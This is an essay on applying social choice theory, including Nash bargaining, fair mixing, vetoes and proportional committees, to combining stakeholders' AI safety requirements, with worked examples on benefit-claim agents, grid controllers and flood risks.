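They also prove that any list of outcomes can be the set of optimal solutions to some integer program. The fairness guarantees for mixtures therefore carry over to these lotteries. The impossibility theorems, however, do not apply to some classes of programs, such as two-way kidney exchange.

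### A test for new problems

We can predict whether the conflict will arise by looking at what satisfying one more voter does to everyone else. A tennis club that assigns individual lessons can give one member's slot to another without taking away anyone else's lesson, though it may have to move some lessons around. If each member needs just one slot, the club can use the egalitarian rule without giving up efficiency, the Nash product or honest reports. When the club picks an hour for its weekly meeting, accommodating one more member changes the hour for everybody, so the club has to decide which of these goals matters most.

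## Turning safety requirements into approvals

Whether an AI system is safe usually doesn't have a yes-or-no answer, because words like "safe" and "harmful" are vague. Researchers on guaranteed safe AI want to write requirements so precisely that a computer can check them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes three components of this approach. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

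A verifier can seldom rule out harm, but it may be able to prove that the probability of harm is below a limit. Once people have agreed on the limit, a system either meets it or doesn't. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the risk criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation, but they don't propose a way to combine the criteria of people who still disagree.

### Existing proposals

Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) sets out a plan to build such systems for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. The plan includes "quantitative bargaining solutions" for stakeholders with different objectives. In its October 2024 call for proposals for *Safeguarded AI* (2024), ARIA offered £3.4 million for social research and asked which social choice or bargaining methods could best handle irreconcilable differences in goals and risk tolerance. The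 programme has since shifted towards verification tools and cybersecurity, but Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), still lists the same problem as open.

Dalrymple had already named a specific method in *A list of core AI safety problems*, which was online by August 2023. The method would accept different world models and specifications from all stakeholders, then look for a Nash bargaining solution. If the stakeholders couldn't agree, one of them, chosen at random, would decide.

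One of the six teams listed for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, led by Markus Brill, works directly on combining requirements. Its project is called "Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems: A Social Choice Approach". So far, the team has published work on related questions. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) is about which options a society should consider acceptable. Each voter scores the options and marks the ones they find acceptable. The result is a set of options, which can be empty, and someone else decides later which of them to use.

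Dong and colleagues give three reasons to exclude an option: too few people approve it, it is disproportionately bad for a minority, or another option has everyone's approval and this one doesn't. Their preferred rule, the approval-weighted veto core, excludes every option that fewer than half the voters approve. It also lets a minority of $s$ out of $n$ voters exclude up to a fraction $s/(n-s)$ of the options, so 20% of the voters can exclude up to a quarter of them.

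This protects minorities differently from fair mixing. Suppose nine voters approve only option a and one approves only b. The approval-weighted veto core excludes b, while the Nash product rule gives it a weight of 10%. A veto helps a minority keep out what it rejects, while a fair share also gives the minority some of what it wants, even if everyone else rejects that option.

The project also supported work on *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), which treats two methods of training language models on human preferences as voting rules that choose lotteries. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys recent work that uses social choice theory to study how alignment methods combine people's preferences. Choosing a lottery doesn't by itself protect minorities. For example, a well-known type called the maximal lottery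 is one that no other lottery beats in a pairwise majority comparison. With approval ballots, an outcome's majority margin over another is the difference between their approval counts, so a maximal lottery puts all its probability on the most-approved outcomes and is no fairer to minorities than the utilitarian rule.

Nobody appears to have applied fair mixing to safety specifications, so its implications for safety requirements have to be worked out from the theorems. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) may be the closest in subject, since it is about finding lotteries that people will accept.

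### From requirements to approval sets

The outcomes are candidate AI systems, or different policies for running one system. Each stakeholder states a requirement, and their approval set contains every candidate that the verifier can show meets it. Stakeholders therefore reject a safe system if the verifier cannot show that it is safe.

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) already applies approval voting and other voting rules to policies. The paper represents each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a convex set, so a mixture of two policies is also a policy.

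Two stakeholders with the same requirement can have different approval sets. Suppose two electricity companies both require the chance of a blackout to be below one in a million per year. If they trust different models of the grid, they may approve different control systems.

The translation loses some information. A controller whose risk is slightly above the limit counts the same as one that is certain to cause a blackout, and a controller far below the limit gets no extra credit. Dalrymple's list gives a reason not to give extra credit. If an AI system always gains by making success more likely, it has an incentive to acquire more power, so the list suggests capping the score at a reasonable probability, such as 98%.

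If no candidate meets someone's requirement, the product is zero for every mixture, so all mixtures tie under the Nash product rule. Stakeholders would have to find another candidate, relax the requirement or leave that person out.

### When mixing is unnecessary

If some candidate meets every requirement, all the main rules always pick a candidate that everyone approves. For the efficient rules, this follows from efficiency. Under the conditional utilitarian and maximum payment rules, each voter gives their share to unanimously approved candidates, because no others have as many supporters. Under random priority, such a candidate always stays on the list, so each voter in turn can narrow the list to candidates they approve.

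Mixing therefore matters only when requirements conflict. Dong and colleagues analysed data in which people ranked four AI-generated answers to each of 319 ethical prompts and could mark answers as unacceptable. For 175 of the prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to everyone. For the other 144, every answer was unacceptable to at least one person. These were small sets of ready-made answers, so the figures don't show how often engineers could design a system that satisfies everyone.

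Doing nothing is often a candidate too. Many safety requirements are prohibitions, and a system that is switched off breaks none of them. Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing, so doing nothing meets it by definition. If every stakeholder has only requirements of this kind, all the rules select leaving the system off.

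A conflict arises only if somebody wants the system to do something. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that safe design always involves some trade-off with useful capabilities, so a conflict is likely. Inaction can also be dangerous. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that it isn't safe to disable a self-driving car's controller while the car is in use. The relevant candidate in that case is a backup system that stops the car, and a verifier would have to check that system too.

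### Logging against privacy

Suppose a city is considering an AI agent to process benefit claims. It has three options:

- **L:** the agent runs and keeps full logs, including who made each claim.
- **P:** the agent runs and keeps no personal data.
- **O:** the agent stays off, and staff process the claims.

Four auditors require the agent to log all its decisions in full, and three privacy groups require it to keep no personal data. These requirements conflict only while the agent is running. Option O, not running the agent, meets both, so it gets all the weight.

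Now three claimants' groups join and demand faster decisions than the staff can deliver. The claimants' groups approve L and P, the auditors approve L and O, and the privacy groups approve P and O. Any two of the three requirements are compatible, but no option meets all three.

Each stakeholder rejects exactly one option, so the satisfaction probabilities are $1 - z_P$ for the auditors, $1 - z_L$ for the privacy groups and $1 - z_O$ for the claimants. These three numbers always sum to 2. The Nash product rule maximizes

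$$(1 - z_P)^4\,(1 - z_L)^3\,(1 - z_O)^3,$$

which is largest when they are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 3. They are then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6.

| Rule | L | P | O | Auditors | Privacy groups | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Egalitarian | 33% | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Conditional utilitarian | 50% | 0 | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The city could carry out the mixture by assigning claims to L, P and O at random. (Whether a privacy group should accept a process that meets its requirement for only 60% of claims is a separate question.)

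The result changes if the auditors and privacy groups also want fast decisions. The auditors then approve only L and the privacy groups only P, while the claimants still approve both. The Nash product rule puts 4/7 on L and 3/7 on P, so the claimants are fully satisfied, while the auditors get 57% and the privacy groups 43%.

Voting on each requirement separately would not help. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* (2024) warns that simple ways of combining judgements can lead to logically inconsistent conclusions. For example, suppose one official wants logging and speed, another wants privacy and speed, and a third wants logging and privacy. Each requirement has a two-thirds majority, but none of the three options can meet all three. Voting on whole systems avoids this because the city could adopt any of the candidates.

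### Which candidates are on the list

Engineers might remove the conflict in the benefits example by designing a fourth option. If it logged every decision in a way that satisfied the auditors, stored no personal data, and kept the agent fast, it would meet all ten requirements and get all the weight. A group should therefore look for new designs before dividing the weight among the options it has.

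Removing a candidate can matter just as much. If a city official rules out O because staff cost too much, L gets 4/7 and P gets 3/7. Nobody's requirements have changed, but the claimants go from 60% to 100%, while the auditors drop from 80% to 57% and the privacy groups from 60% to 43%. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that an AI system's task usually implies hard constraints that stakeholders may not fully know about. Whoever decides which constraints are hard has a lot of influence over the result.

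Adding near-copies of a candidate can also change the outcome under some rules. Suppose the developer submits two versions of L that differ only in the layout of their logs. The Nash product rule still gives them 40% between them, because stakeholders care only about their combined weight. Under the conditional utilitarian rule, the auditors now split their shares among three equally popular candidates instead of two. The combined share of the versions of L rises from 50% to 57%, and the privacy groups' share falls from 50% to 43%.

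Veto rules can also be sensitive to copies. Dong and colleagues define a basic version, the disapproval veto core, under which a group of $s$ out of $n$ voters can block an option if they all reject it and all prefer more than a fraction $1 - s/n$ of the options to it. Suppose three out of ten voters reject one of four options and approve the other three. They prefer 75% of the options to the rejected one, which is above the 70% threshold, so they can block it. Adding a copy of the rejected option lowers that share to 60% (three of five), so they can no longer block either one.

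### One requirement or five

A stakeholder with five requirements could count as one voter who approves only candidates that meet all five, or as five voters with one requirement each. Suppose a regulator has five requirements and a hospital has one. System x meets all of the regulator's requirements but not the hospital's. System y meets the hospital's requirement and two of the regulator's.

| How the regulator counts | Weight on x | Weight on y |
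|---|---|---|
| One voter who needs all five | 50% | 50% |
| Five voters | 75% | 25% |
| Five voters with a fifth of a vote each | 37.5% | 62.5% |

In the second row, both systems satisfy two of the regulator's five voters, so those two voters don't affect the result. The other three approve only x and outnumber the hospital three to one. A regulator could exploit this by taking a requirement that y fails and splitting it into several narrower ones. For example, "No data leaks" could become separate requirements for names, addresses and medical records.

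Giving each stakeholder one vote to divide among its requirements removes this advantage, and the Nash product rule can handle fractional votes as it handles unequal contributions. But the regulator now does worse than it would as a single voter, because the ballots show that y meets some of its requirements. This makes sense if partial compliance is useful. If the five requirements only work as a package, the regulator should count as one voter.

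Treating requirements as separate voters can also hide a complete failure. Suppose there are five systems and five requirements, and each system breaks a different requirement. The Nash product rule gives every system a weight of 20%, so each requirement has an 80% chance of being met, but the chance of meeting all five is zero because every system breaks one.

The egalitarian rule is less sensitive to how people count voters. In the example with x and y, it gives each system half the weight in all three cases, because its result does not depend on how many voters share an approval set.

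### Who counts as a stakeholder

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* doesn't count the company that controls an AI system as one of its stakeholders. In the benefits example, including the company would change the mixture, even though it would be only one voter among eleven. Suppose it wants the agent to run, and so approves L and P. The satisfaction probabilities are then in the ratio 4 : 3 : 4, and the mixture is 45% L, 27% P and 27% O. The agent would process 73% of the claims instead of 60%. The auditors' satisfaction probability would fall from 80% to 73%, and the privacy groups' from 60% to 55%.

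A company could also gain influence by encouraging allied organizations to register as stakeholders. To prevent this, a group could weight organizations by the number of people they represent, but people can belong to several organizations or none, and a system may harm people who never use it.

The same problem comes up if a group sets some limits before it votes, because the guarantees apply only to the candidates that remain. If a legal limit removes everything a stakeholder approves, no voting rule can give that stakeholder a positive share. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that researchers report what a safety constraint excludes, who defined it and whether it disproportionately suppresses some populations.

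### Overstated requirements

Stakeholders may claim to need more than they do. A verifier can prove that a system meets a stated limit, but can't check whether the stakeholder needs a limit that strict.

Suppose a grid controller comes in a fast version and a cautious one, and ten stakeholders would accept either. One of them prefers the cautious version and falsely claims that the fast one breaks its requirement. The cautious version is now the only one with unanimous approval, so it gets all the weight. If another stakeholder responds by claiming to accept only the fast version, the Nash product rule gives each version half the weight, even though the two stakeholders' real requirements don't conflict.

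Under the Nash product rule, misreporting can at most double a stakeholder's chance of an acceptable outcome. That guarantee doesn't cover the gain here, because the stakeholder who wanted more caution already had a 100% chance. They gained because they preferred one acceptable version to another, which an approve-or-reject ballot can't record. A similar problem would arise if stakeholders set their limits higher or lower depending on what they expected others to accept.

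Dong and colleagues ask for scores as well as approvals, so their ballots record such preferences. But they assume voters are truthful and leave incentives to future work.

### What happens without an agreement

The Nash product rule omits one part of Nash's bargaining solution, which is what happens if the parties don't agree. Let $d_i$ be stakeholder $i$'s satisfaction probability under this fallback. The bargaining solution considers only mixtures that leave nobody below the fallback, and maximizes the product of the gains:

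$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} (U_i - d_i).$$

The Nash product rule is the special case where every $d_i$ is zero, which assumes that disagreement would satisfy nobody. For an AI system, however, the natural fallback may be to leave it off, which satisfies everyone who requires only that the system not do certain things.

In the benefits example, this gives the auditors and privacy groups $d_i = 1$ and the claimants $d_i = 0$. The auditors and privacy groups can gain nothing from an agreement, and any weight on L or P would leave some of them worse off. The agent therefore stays off and the claimants get nothing, which violates even positive share. The Nash product rule would have given them 60%. Any stakeholder who is satisfied by inaction can veto every candidate that breaks their requirement.

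If everyone needs the agent to run, the fallback satisfies no one, and both methods again give a mixture of 4/7 on L and 3/7 on P.

Fair shares can also fail when everyone can gain. Suppose six stakeholders approve only L and four approve only P. At present, L handles half the claims, and the other half go unprocessed, which satisfies nobody. The fallback is 1/2 for the six and 0 for the four. The bargaining solution maximizes $(z_L - \tfrac12)^6\,z_P^4$, which gives 80% to L and 20% to P. Unanimous fair share would entitle the four to 40% of all claims, but they get 40% of only the half that is still open to negotiation.

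We can see where the proof of core fair share breaks down. If everyone can gain, the argument for the central inequality still works, but with gains in place of satisfaction probabilities:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i - d_i}{U^*_i - d_i} \le n.$$

The earlier proof added up the ratios for a group that wanted to leave and relied on everyone else's ratios being zero or more, but ratios can now be negative. If all the weight moved to P, its four supporters would each have a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5, for a total of 20. The other six would each have a ratio of −0.5/0.3, for a total of −10. The sum is 10, which satisfies the inequality even though the four would gain by leaving with their 40%. The core property holds only against alternatives that leave no one outside the group below the fallback.

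The next table shows how much the fallback matters in the benefits example with ten stakeholders.

| Fallback | L | P | O | Auditors | Privacy groups | Claimants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is satisfied | 40% | 20% | 40% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| The agent stays off | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| L is already in use and continues | 100% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| A random stakeholder chooses | 35% | 30% | 35% | 70% | 65% | 65% |

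One argument for making inaction the fallback is that people shouldn't have to bargain for protection from a system they never asked for. But the claimants could reply that slow decisions also hurt them, and that this fallback lets any objector stop the agent. If L is already in use, making the status quo the fallback favors L's supporters. The fallback is an input to a bargaining formula, so a group has to justify its choice of fallback separately.

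The last row is the fallback that Dalrymple proposed, assuming that stakeholders choose at random among the options they approve. It gives everyone at least $1/n$, because each stakeholder has a $1/n$ chance of being the one who chooses. It also gives members of a group with identical approval sets at least the group's proportional share. The bargaining solution keeps both guarantees, since it leaves nobody worse off than the fallback would.

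Group fair share can still fail. In the five-voter example, suppose each voter would choose the most popular outcome they approve, with ties split equally. The fallback is then the conditional utilitarian mixture. Bargaining moves the weight on b and c to a and d, which, as we saw earlier, leaves voters 3 and 4 short of their group fair share. If voters instead choose at random among all the outcomes they approve, bargaining leads to 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, the same as the Nash product rule. So whether group fair share holds can depend on how voters choose among the outcomes they approve.

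A commenter on Dalrymple's list raises a more serious objection. Suppose a few fanatics want a powerful AI to hurt everyone they consider a heretic. If one of them might become the random decision-maker, others would make large concessions to avoid the worst outcome, so a tiny group could dominate the negotiations. The approve-or-reject model doesn't show this danger because all unacceptable outcomes count as equally bad. With a thousand stakeholders, a single fanatic lowers everyone else's chance of an acceptable outcome by at most 0.1 percentage points, and a small chance of torture counts the same as an equal chance of an incomplete log.

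## What a guaranteed probability is worth to a safety requirement

With ten stakeholders, individual fair share guarantees each a 10% chance that the chosen system meets their requirement. Three stakeholders with the same requirement get 30%, and nine get 90%. A club member who can attend one meeting in ten still has some reason to join. But a 10% chance of getting a controller that ensures a hospital never loses power is of little use to someone who requires this. They would normally ask for something like 99.9999%.

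### How high a floor can go

No rule can guarantee everyone a high probability of satisfaction when their requirements conflict. If $k$ requirements are mutually incompatible, every candidate system meets at most one of them. Their probabilities of being met therefore add up to at most 1, so the lowest is at most $1/k$. With two such requirements, at least one has a 50% chance or less of being met.

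When requirements are partly compatible, a mixture can guarantee each one a higher probability. In the benefits example, the city could meet any two of the demands for logging, privacy and speed, and the egalitarian rule gave everyone 67%. But a mixture still can't guarantee every requirement a high probability if no candidate meets them all, because the chances of failure add up. Suppose a mixture leaves each of $k$ requirements with a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The probability that at least one fails is then at most $k\varepsilon$. If $k\varepsilon$ is below 1, there is some chance that none fails, so the mixture must include a candidate that meets every requirement.

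With fewer than 100 different requirements, a mixture can guarantee everyone at least a 99% probability of being satisfied only if a single candidate satisfies everybody, which makes the mixture unnecessary. The same is true of a 99.9999% guarantee with fewer than a million requirements.

Suppose there are 100 requirements and 100 candidate systems, and each candidate breaks a different requirement. A mixture that puts a weight of 1% on each candidate gives every stakeholder a 99% chance that their requirement is met, but whichever system the group draws will still break somebody's requirement.

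### One draw, many draws or a rotation

Many safety requirements have the form "never X", and for these, how a group carries out its mixture matters a lot. Suppose the city in the benefits example must run the agent, and chooses between L, which logs everything, and P, which stores no personal data. One side requires that the agent never make a decision without a full log, and the other requires that it never store personal data. The mixture gives L and P half the weight each.

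| How the city uses the mixture | Chance that every decision has a full log | Chance that the agent never stores personal data |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, which settles the matter for good | 50% | 50% |
| A new draw for each of ten claims | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| L and P in alternation | 0 | 0 |

A single draw satisfies exactly one of the two requirements, while alternation violates both within two claims. If the city draws again after a year, there is a 50% chance that the second result differs from the first, in which case both requirements are violated.

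The theorems give $U_i = 0.5$ in all three cases because they add up weights regardless of how long a requirement has to hold. For a lasting requirement, $U_i$ is the probability of success only if the group draws once. In a rotation, the stakeholder's real utility is 0 until the share of time that meets the requirement reaches 100%, when it jumps to 1. This threshold function is not concave, so the central inequality, which assumes concavity, and the guarantees that rest on it do not apply to a rotation.

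Order also matters, though a mixture doesn't specify one. If the agent runs L in January and P in February, the personal data from January is still on the server in February. Running P first would at least keep personal data off the server in January.

Rotation does better than a single draw when each violation harms a separate person and causes no further harm. If a privacy group mainly wants to protect as many claimants as possible, handling 60% of claims without storing data is certain to protect 60% of claimants, whereas a single draw with the same weights would protect either all of them or none.

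### Meeting every requirement at once

The Nash product has the same form as the probability that several independent events all happen, but here it isn't the probability that all the requirements hold. In the single draw between L and P, each side's requirement holds with probability 1/2, so the product is 1/4, but the probability that both hold is 0. The product can also be too low. If one candidate met both requirements and another met neither, an even mixture of the two would also have a product of 1/4, but both requirements would hold with probability 1/2.

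Multiplying gives the wrong answer because one draw settles all the requirements together. A regulator who licenses only full compliance should look instead at

$$J(z) = \sum_x z_x\,J_x,$$

where $J_x$ is the probability that candidate $x$ meets every requirement. This is a weighted average, so no mixture can have a higher $J$ than the best single candidate. Anyone who needs all the requirements to hold together therefore has no reason to mix.

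### Systems that comply only with some probability

When a verifier can only put an upper bound on the probability of failure, stakeholders can use the probabilities instead of a yes-or-no ballot. Let $v_{ix}$ be the probability that candidate $x$ meets stakeholder $i$'s requirement, so that $U_i = \sum_x z_x v_{ix}$. These utilities are still linear in the weights, so the central inequality and core fair share still hold, and average fair share holds in a weaker form.

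Suppose one policy meets each of a group's $s$ requirements with probability $v$. Comparing the Nash product mixture with that policy, the central inequality gives

$$\sum_{i \in S} \frac{v}{U^*_i} \le n.$$

Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, as in the proof of average fair share, we get

$$\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} U^*_i \;\ge\; \frac{s}{\sum_{i \in S} 1/U^*_i} \;\ge\; v\cdot\frac{s}{n}.$$

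If six of ten stakeholders have a policy that meets each of their requirements with probability 95%, they are entitled to an average probability of 57%. The group's size limits this guarantee far more than the policy's quality does.

The result is much stronger when the policy suits everybody. With $s = n$, the average is at least $v$, and there is protection for individuals too. Let the policy leave each stakeholder a risk of $\varepsilon$, so that $v = 1 - \varepsilon$. The reciprocals $1/U^*_i$ then add up to at most $n/(1-\varepsilon)$. None of them is below 1, so subtracting $n-1$ for the other stakeholders leaves a limit for each one:

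$$1 - U^*_i \;\le\; \frac{n\varepsilon}{1 + (n-1)\varepsilon} \;<\; n\varepsilon.$$

If ten stakeholders could all have a risk of 0.1%, the Nash product rule keeps each one's risk below 1%. But it may still give one stakeholder several times that 0.1%.

It does so because the product stops favoring the worst-off when everyone's probability is close to 1. For a small risk $r$, the logarithm of $1 - r$ is almost exactly $-r$, so maximizing the product is nearly the same as minimizing the sum of the risks. Suppose three towns below a dam can choose between two controllers, which give them the following annual flood risks.

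| Controller | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Sum of risks | Product of the $U_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0.29% | 0.29% | 0.99710 |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.30% | 0.99700 |

The Nash product rule gives all the weight to the first controller. This makes town 3 almost three times as likely to flood as it would be under the second, while lowering the three towns' total risk by one ten-thousandth. The product strongly favors the worse-off only when their probabilities of an acceptable outcome are much lower than other people's, and here town 3's gains count only 0.3% more than the other towns'. The egalitarian rule picks the second controller.

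Aziz and colleagues proved that misreporting can at most double a voter's utility under the Nash product rule, even for concave utilities. That limit also offers little protection here, because a town with a 99.71% chance of staying dry can't double that chance anyway. If the towns supply their own risk estimates, town 3 can claim a risk of 0.4% under the first controller. The rule then switches to the second, and town 3's true risk falls by almost two thirds.

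Mixing controllers can spread small risks. If one controller endangers only town 1 and another endangers only town 2, alternating between them each year gives each town half the long-run risk it would face if the controller that endangers it ran every year. But mixing cannot bring the sum of the towns' risks below the lowest sum for any single controller, because the mixture's sum is a weighted average of the controllers' sums. If a mixture gives three towns a risk of 0.1% each, at least one of its controllers has risks that sum to no more than 0.3%, so under that controller no town's risk exceeds 0.3%.

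### Whether a chance counts as a share

The case for giving a stakeholder a 10% chance assumes that a chance of something is a fair substitute for part of it. Philosophers and economists have argued about this since at least 1967, when the economist Peter Diamond considered two people with an equal need for one indivisible good. Giving the good to the first person and tossing a coin for it have the same total expected benefit, but Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a chance.

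John Broome argued in *Selecting people randomly* (1984) that a utilitarian approach can't explain when fairness requires random selection. His later theory, as described by Sharadin (2016) in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, is that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. When several people have claims to a single indivisible good, a weighted lottery serves as a surrogate for proportional satisfaction. Saunders (2008), in *The equality of lotteries*, defends a similar view with the example of Brighton and Hove, an English city that caused a public outcry by allocating school places by lottery. Saunders argues that when everyone has an equal claim, an equal chance can substitute for satisfying it, and that a lottery excludes unjust influences that an auction would allow.

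On this view, fairness requires giving a stakeholder whose requirement conflicts with the others a share of $1/n$ in the draw. But Broome's fairness is about how people fare relative to one another. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that candidates with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, even if that is nothing. Alternating between L and P, which breaks both requirements, would then be perfectly fair in outcome, while a single draw, which meets one requirement, offers only a surrogate for that fairness. To prefer the draw, we need the further premise that requirements ought to be met. That premise is the reason for having safety requirements, and it does not support a draw when a better system is available.

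Philosophers disagree about how much group size should matter, much as the voting rules differ on it. In 1977 John Taurek discussed a case in which a supply of medicine can save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, so that each of the six has an equal chance of survival. Jens Timmermann's *The individualist lottery* (2004) proposes drawing one of the six at random, saving that person, and then saving anyone else who can then be saved. In *Kamm on fairness* (1998), Broome argues that only the coin toss is fair, but that one should save the five without tossing, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness.

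| Procedure | Chance for each of the five | Chance for the one | Voting rule with the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | Egalitarian |
| Individualist lottery | 5/6 | 1/6 | Nash product |
| Save the five | 1 | 0 | Utilitarian |

Defenders of the individualist lottery want to treat people as individuals, without adding up their claims, yet they still give a larger group a better chance. Robert Huseby's *Spinning the Wheel or Tossing a Coin?* (2011) rejects this combination, arguing that if one sets consequences aside, the defences of the individualist lottery are implausible and anyone who must use a chance procedure should toss a coin. The economic argument for taking group size into account, that each voter owns an equal part of the decision, doesn't depend on settling this dispute, but it is harder to apply to a person's safety than to a club's timetable.

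Broome's reason for saving the five grows stronger as the stakes rise, because there is more harm to weigh against the unfairness. Aziz and colleagues likewise limit their case for mixing to frequent, low-stakes decisions. Repeating the draw also makes a mixture's outcome fairer. A member who can attend 20% of meetings will attend about 200 of the next thousand, while a stakeholder with a 20% chance in a single draw will probably get nothing. A "never X" requirement needs a single draw, so the argument for mixing is weakest for such requirements.

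Some conflicts are also about facts rather than competing claims. If two engineers disagree about whether a controller will fail, at least one is wrong, and more testing would be a better response than a lottery. When stakeholders speak for patients or residents, the people who bear the loss may never have agreed to a lottery.

### An equal say in the decision

Another defence of mixing doesn't depend on what people get. Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026), in *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, argue that people value an equal say in a decision for its own sake. They cite a woman whose traffic case was dismissed but who left court angry because the judge had never heard her evidence.

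Caiata and colleagues study systems that repeatedly choose between actions, each of which gives every participant a reward. A participant's decision share is the probability that the system chooses one of that participant's favorite actions. A policy is procedurally fair if it can be split into $n$ equal parts, one for each participant, with each part going only to that participant's favorites. This is decomposability, with favorites in place of approved outcomes. They maximize the product of the decision shares, which is the Nash product rule applied to ballots on which people approve only their favorites, and prove that the result is in the core for decision shares.

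The core for decision shares can be quite different from the core for rewards. In one of the paper's examples, the first participant gets 1 from action A and 0.99 from action B, while the second gets 0 from A and 1 from B. Maximizing the product of the rewards selects B every time, whereas equal decision shares require choosing each action half the time.

If the rewards are probabilities that a system meets a safety requirement, choosing B gives the two stakeholders 99% and 100%. Equal decision shares give them 99.5% and 50%, so the second stakeholder loses half their protection to halve the first's 1% risk. Caiata and colleagues would accept this loss, since they do not consider inefficiency a defect when it comes from preserving representation. That loss seems far too large for a safety requirement. Approval ballots avoid it if stakeholders approve every system that meets a stated minimum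 probability, instead of only the safest one. With a minimum of 99%, both approve B.

The typical loss was small in the simulations, which covered 7,776 combinations of participants, actions and preferences. Each column of the table lists the policies' scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What the policy optimizes | Equal say | Equality of rewards | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of decision shares | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
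| Product of rewards | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Lowest reward | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Total reward | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Equality of rewards | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The first row has the best balance, as Caiata and colleagues emphasize, but its perfect score for equal say is guaranteed by design. The equality scores are easy to misread because they are based on squared differences. If two participants' rewards differ by 0.2 when they could have been equal, the score is still 0.96. In a test with the rankings of 50 real voters, equal say reduced the total reward more, and the policy achieved 90% of the maximum possible.

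The algorithm for unknown rewards raises a more serious safety problem, because it has to try random actions to learn what people prefer, though it does so less often over time. With the settings used for the real voters, it makes about 4,500 random choices in 100,000 steps. A "never X" requirement would almost certainly fail during the learning phase, so the group would need to run that phase in a simulation or remove the dangerous actions first.

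### Floors and vetoes

A group could set a minimum for each stakeholder and use the product only to choose among the mixtures that meet it. Suppose nine stakeholders approve only outcome a and one approves only b. There are two natural ways to add a minimum of 20%.

| Method | Weight on a | Weight on b |
|---|---|---|
| Product without a floor | 90% | 10% |
| Product, restricted to mixtures that give everyone at least 20% | 80% | 20% |
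| Product of the amounts above 20% | 74% | 26% |

Both methods give the nine less than the 90% that unanimous fair share promises them, so a floor has to come at the expense of some group's guarantee. The methods differ most near certainty. Both controllers meet a 99% floor for the three towns, and the restricted product is still largest with the first controller alone, which puts all the risk on town 3. The other method multiplies the amounts by which the towns' probabilities exceed the floor. These are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.0071 for the first controller and 0.009 each for the second. Their product is largest with about 16% of the weight on the first controller and 84% on the second, which leaves the towns with risks of about 0.08%, 0.08% and 0.13%.

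The result depends on the floor the group chooses. With a floor of 95%, the same method puts about 86% of the weight on the first controller. The second method is also Nash's bargaining solution with the floor as the fallback, so it has the weaker core property from the previous section.

A veto fits a prohibition more naturally than a share of the probability does. But if every stakeholder has a veto and their requirements conflict, every candidate is rejected. That can be the right outcome when the group can wait for a better design. When the system is already running, or when people need what it provides, the veto favors whoever is content with inaction. Proportional vetoes, like the approval-weighted veto core, reduce this power, but they also mean a small group can't be sure of blocking a system that breaks its requirement.

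Sometimes the group can use more than one system. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025) notes a suggestion from the AI alignment literature that if a subgroup would do better by leaving with its share, that can be a reason to build it a separate AI system. In the benefits example, claimants who care about privacy could use P and the rest could use L. This resembles the assignment problems in which fairness and efficiency don't conflict. Separate systems work for requirements about how a system treats the stakeholder's own people. They wouldn't satisfy the auditors, who want a log of every decision, and three towns below one dam can't each have their own controller.

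### A proportional bundle of safeguards

Stakeholders could choose which safeguards to add to one system instead of choosing between whole systems. Suppose all safeguards cost the same, the budget covers $k$ of them, and each stakeholder judges a bundle by how many of its safeguards they approve. They don't need a lottery, because the system can have several safeguards at once.

Choosing a bundle of $k$ safeguards is the same problem as electing a committee of $k$ members with approval ballots. With $n$ stakeholders, a group of $n/k$ can claim one safeguard. A bundle is in the core if no group could use its claims to choose another set in which every member approves of more safeguards than in the bundle.

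Suppose ten stakeholders choose five safeguards, so any two stakeholders can claim one safeguard. Six approve only monitoring measures and four approve only privacy measures, and there are at least five measures of each kind. Choosing the five most-approved safeguards would include no privacy measures. A bundle in the core has three monitoring measures and two privacy measures. If it had four monitoring measures and only one privacy measure, the four privacy stakeholders could do better by claiming two privacy measures.

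Whether such a bundle always exists was an open question from 2017 until 2026. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters) proved that one exists in elections with at most seven different approval sets. *Nash Core in Multiwinner Election* (Goel, Jiang and Zhou, 2026) extended the result to any eight voters with equal weight. In September, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that a bundle in the core exists for any number of voters and candidates. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with them, and the theorem has a machine-checked proof in Lean.

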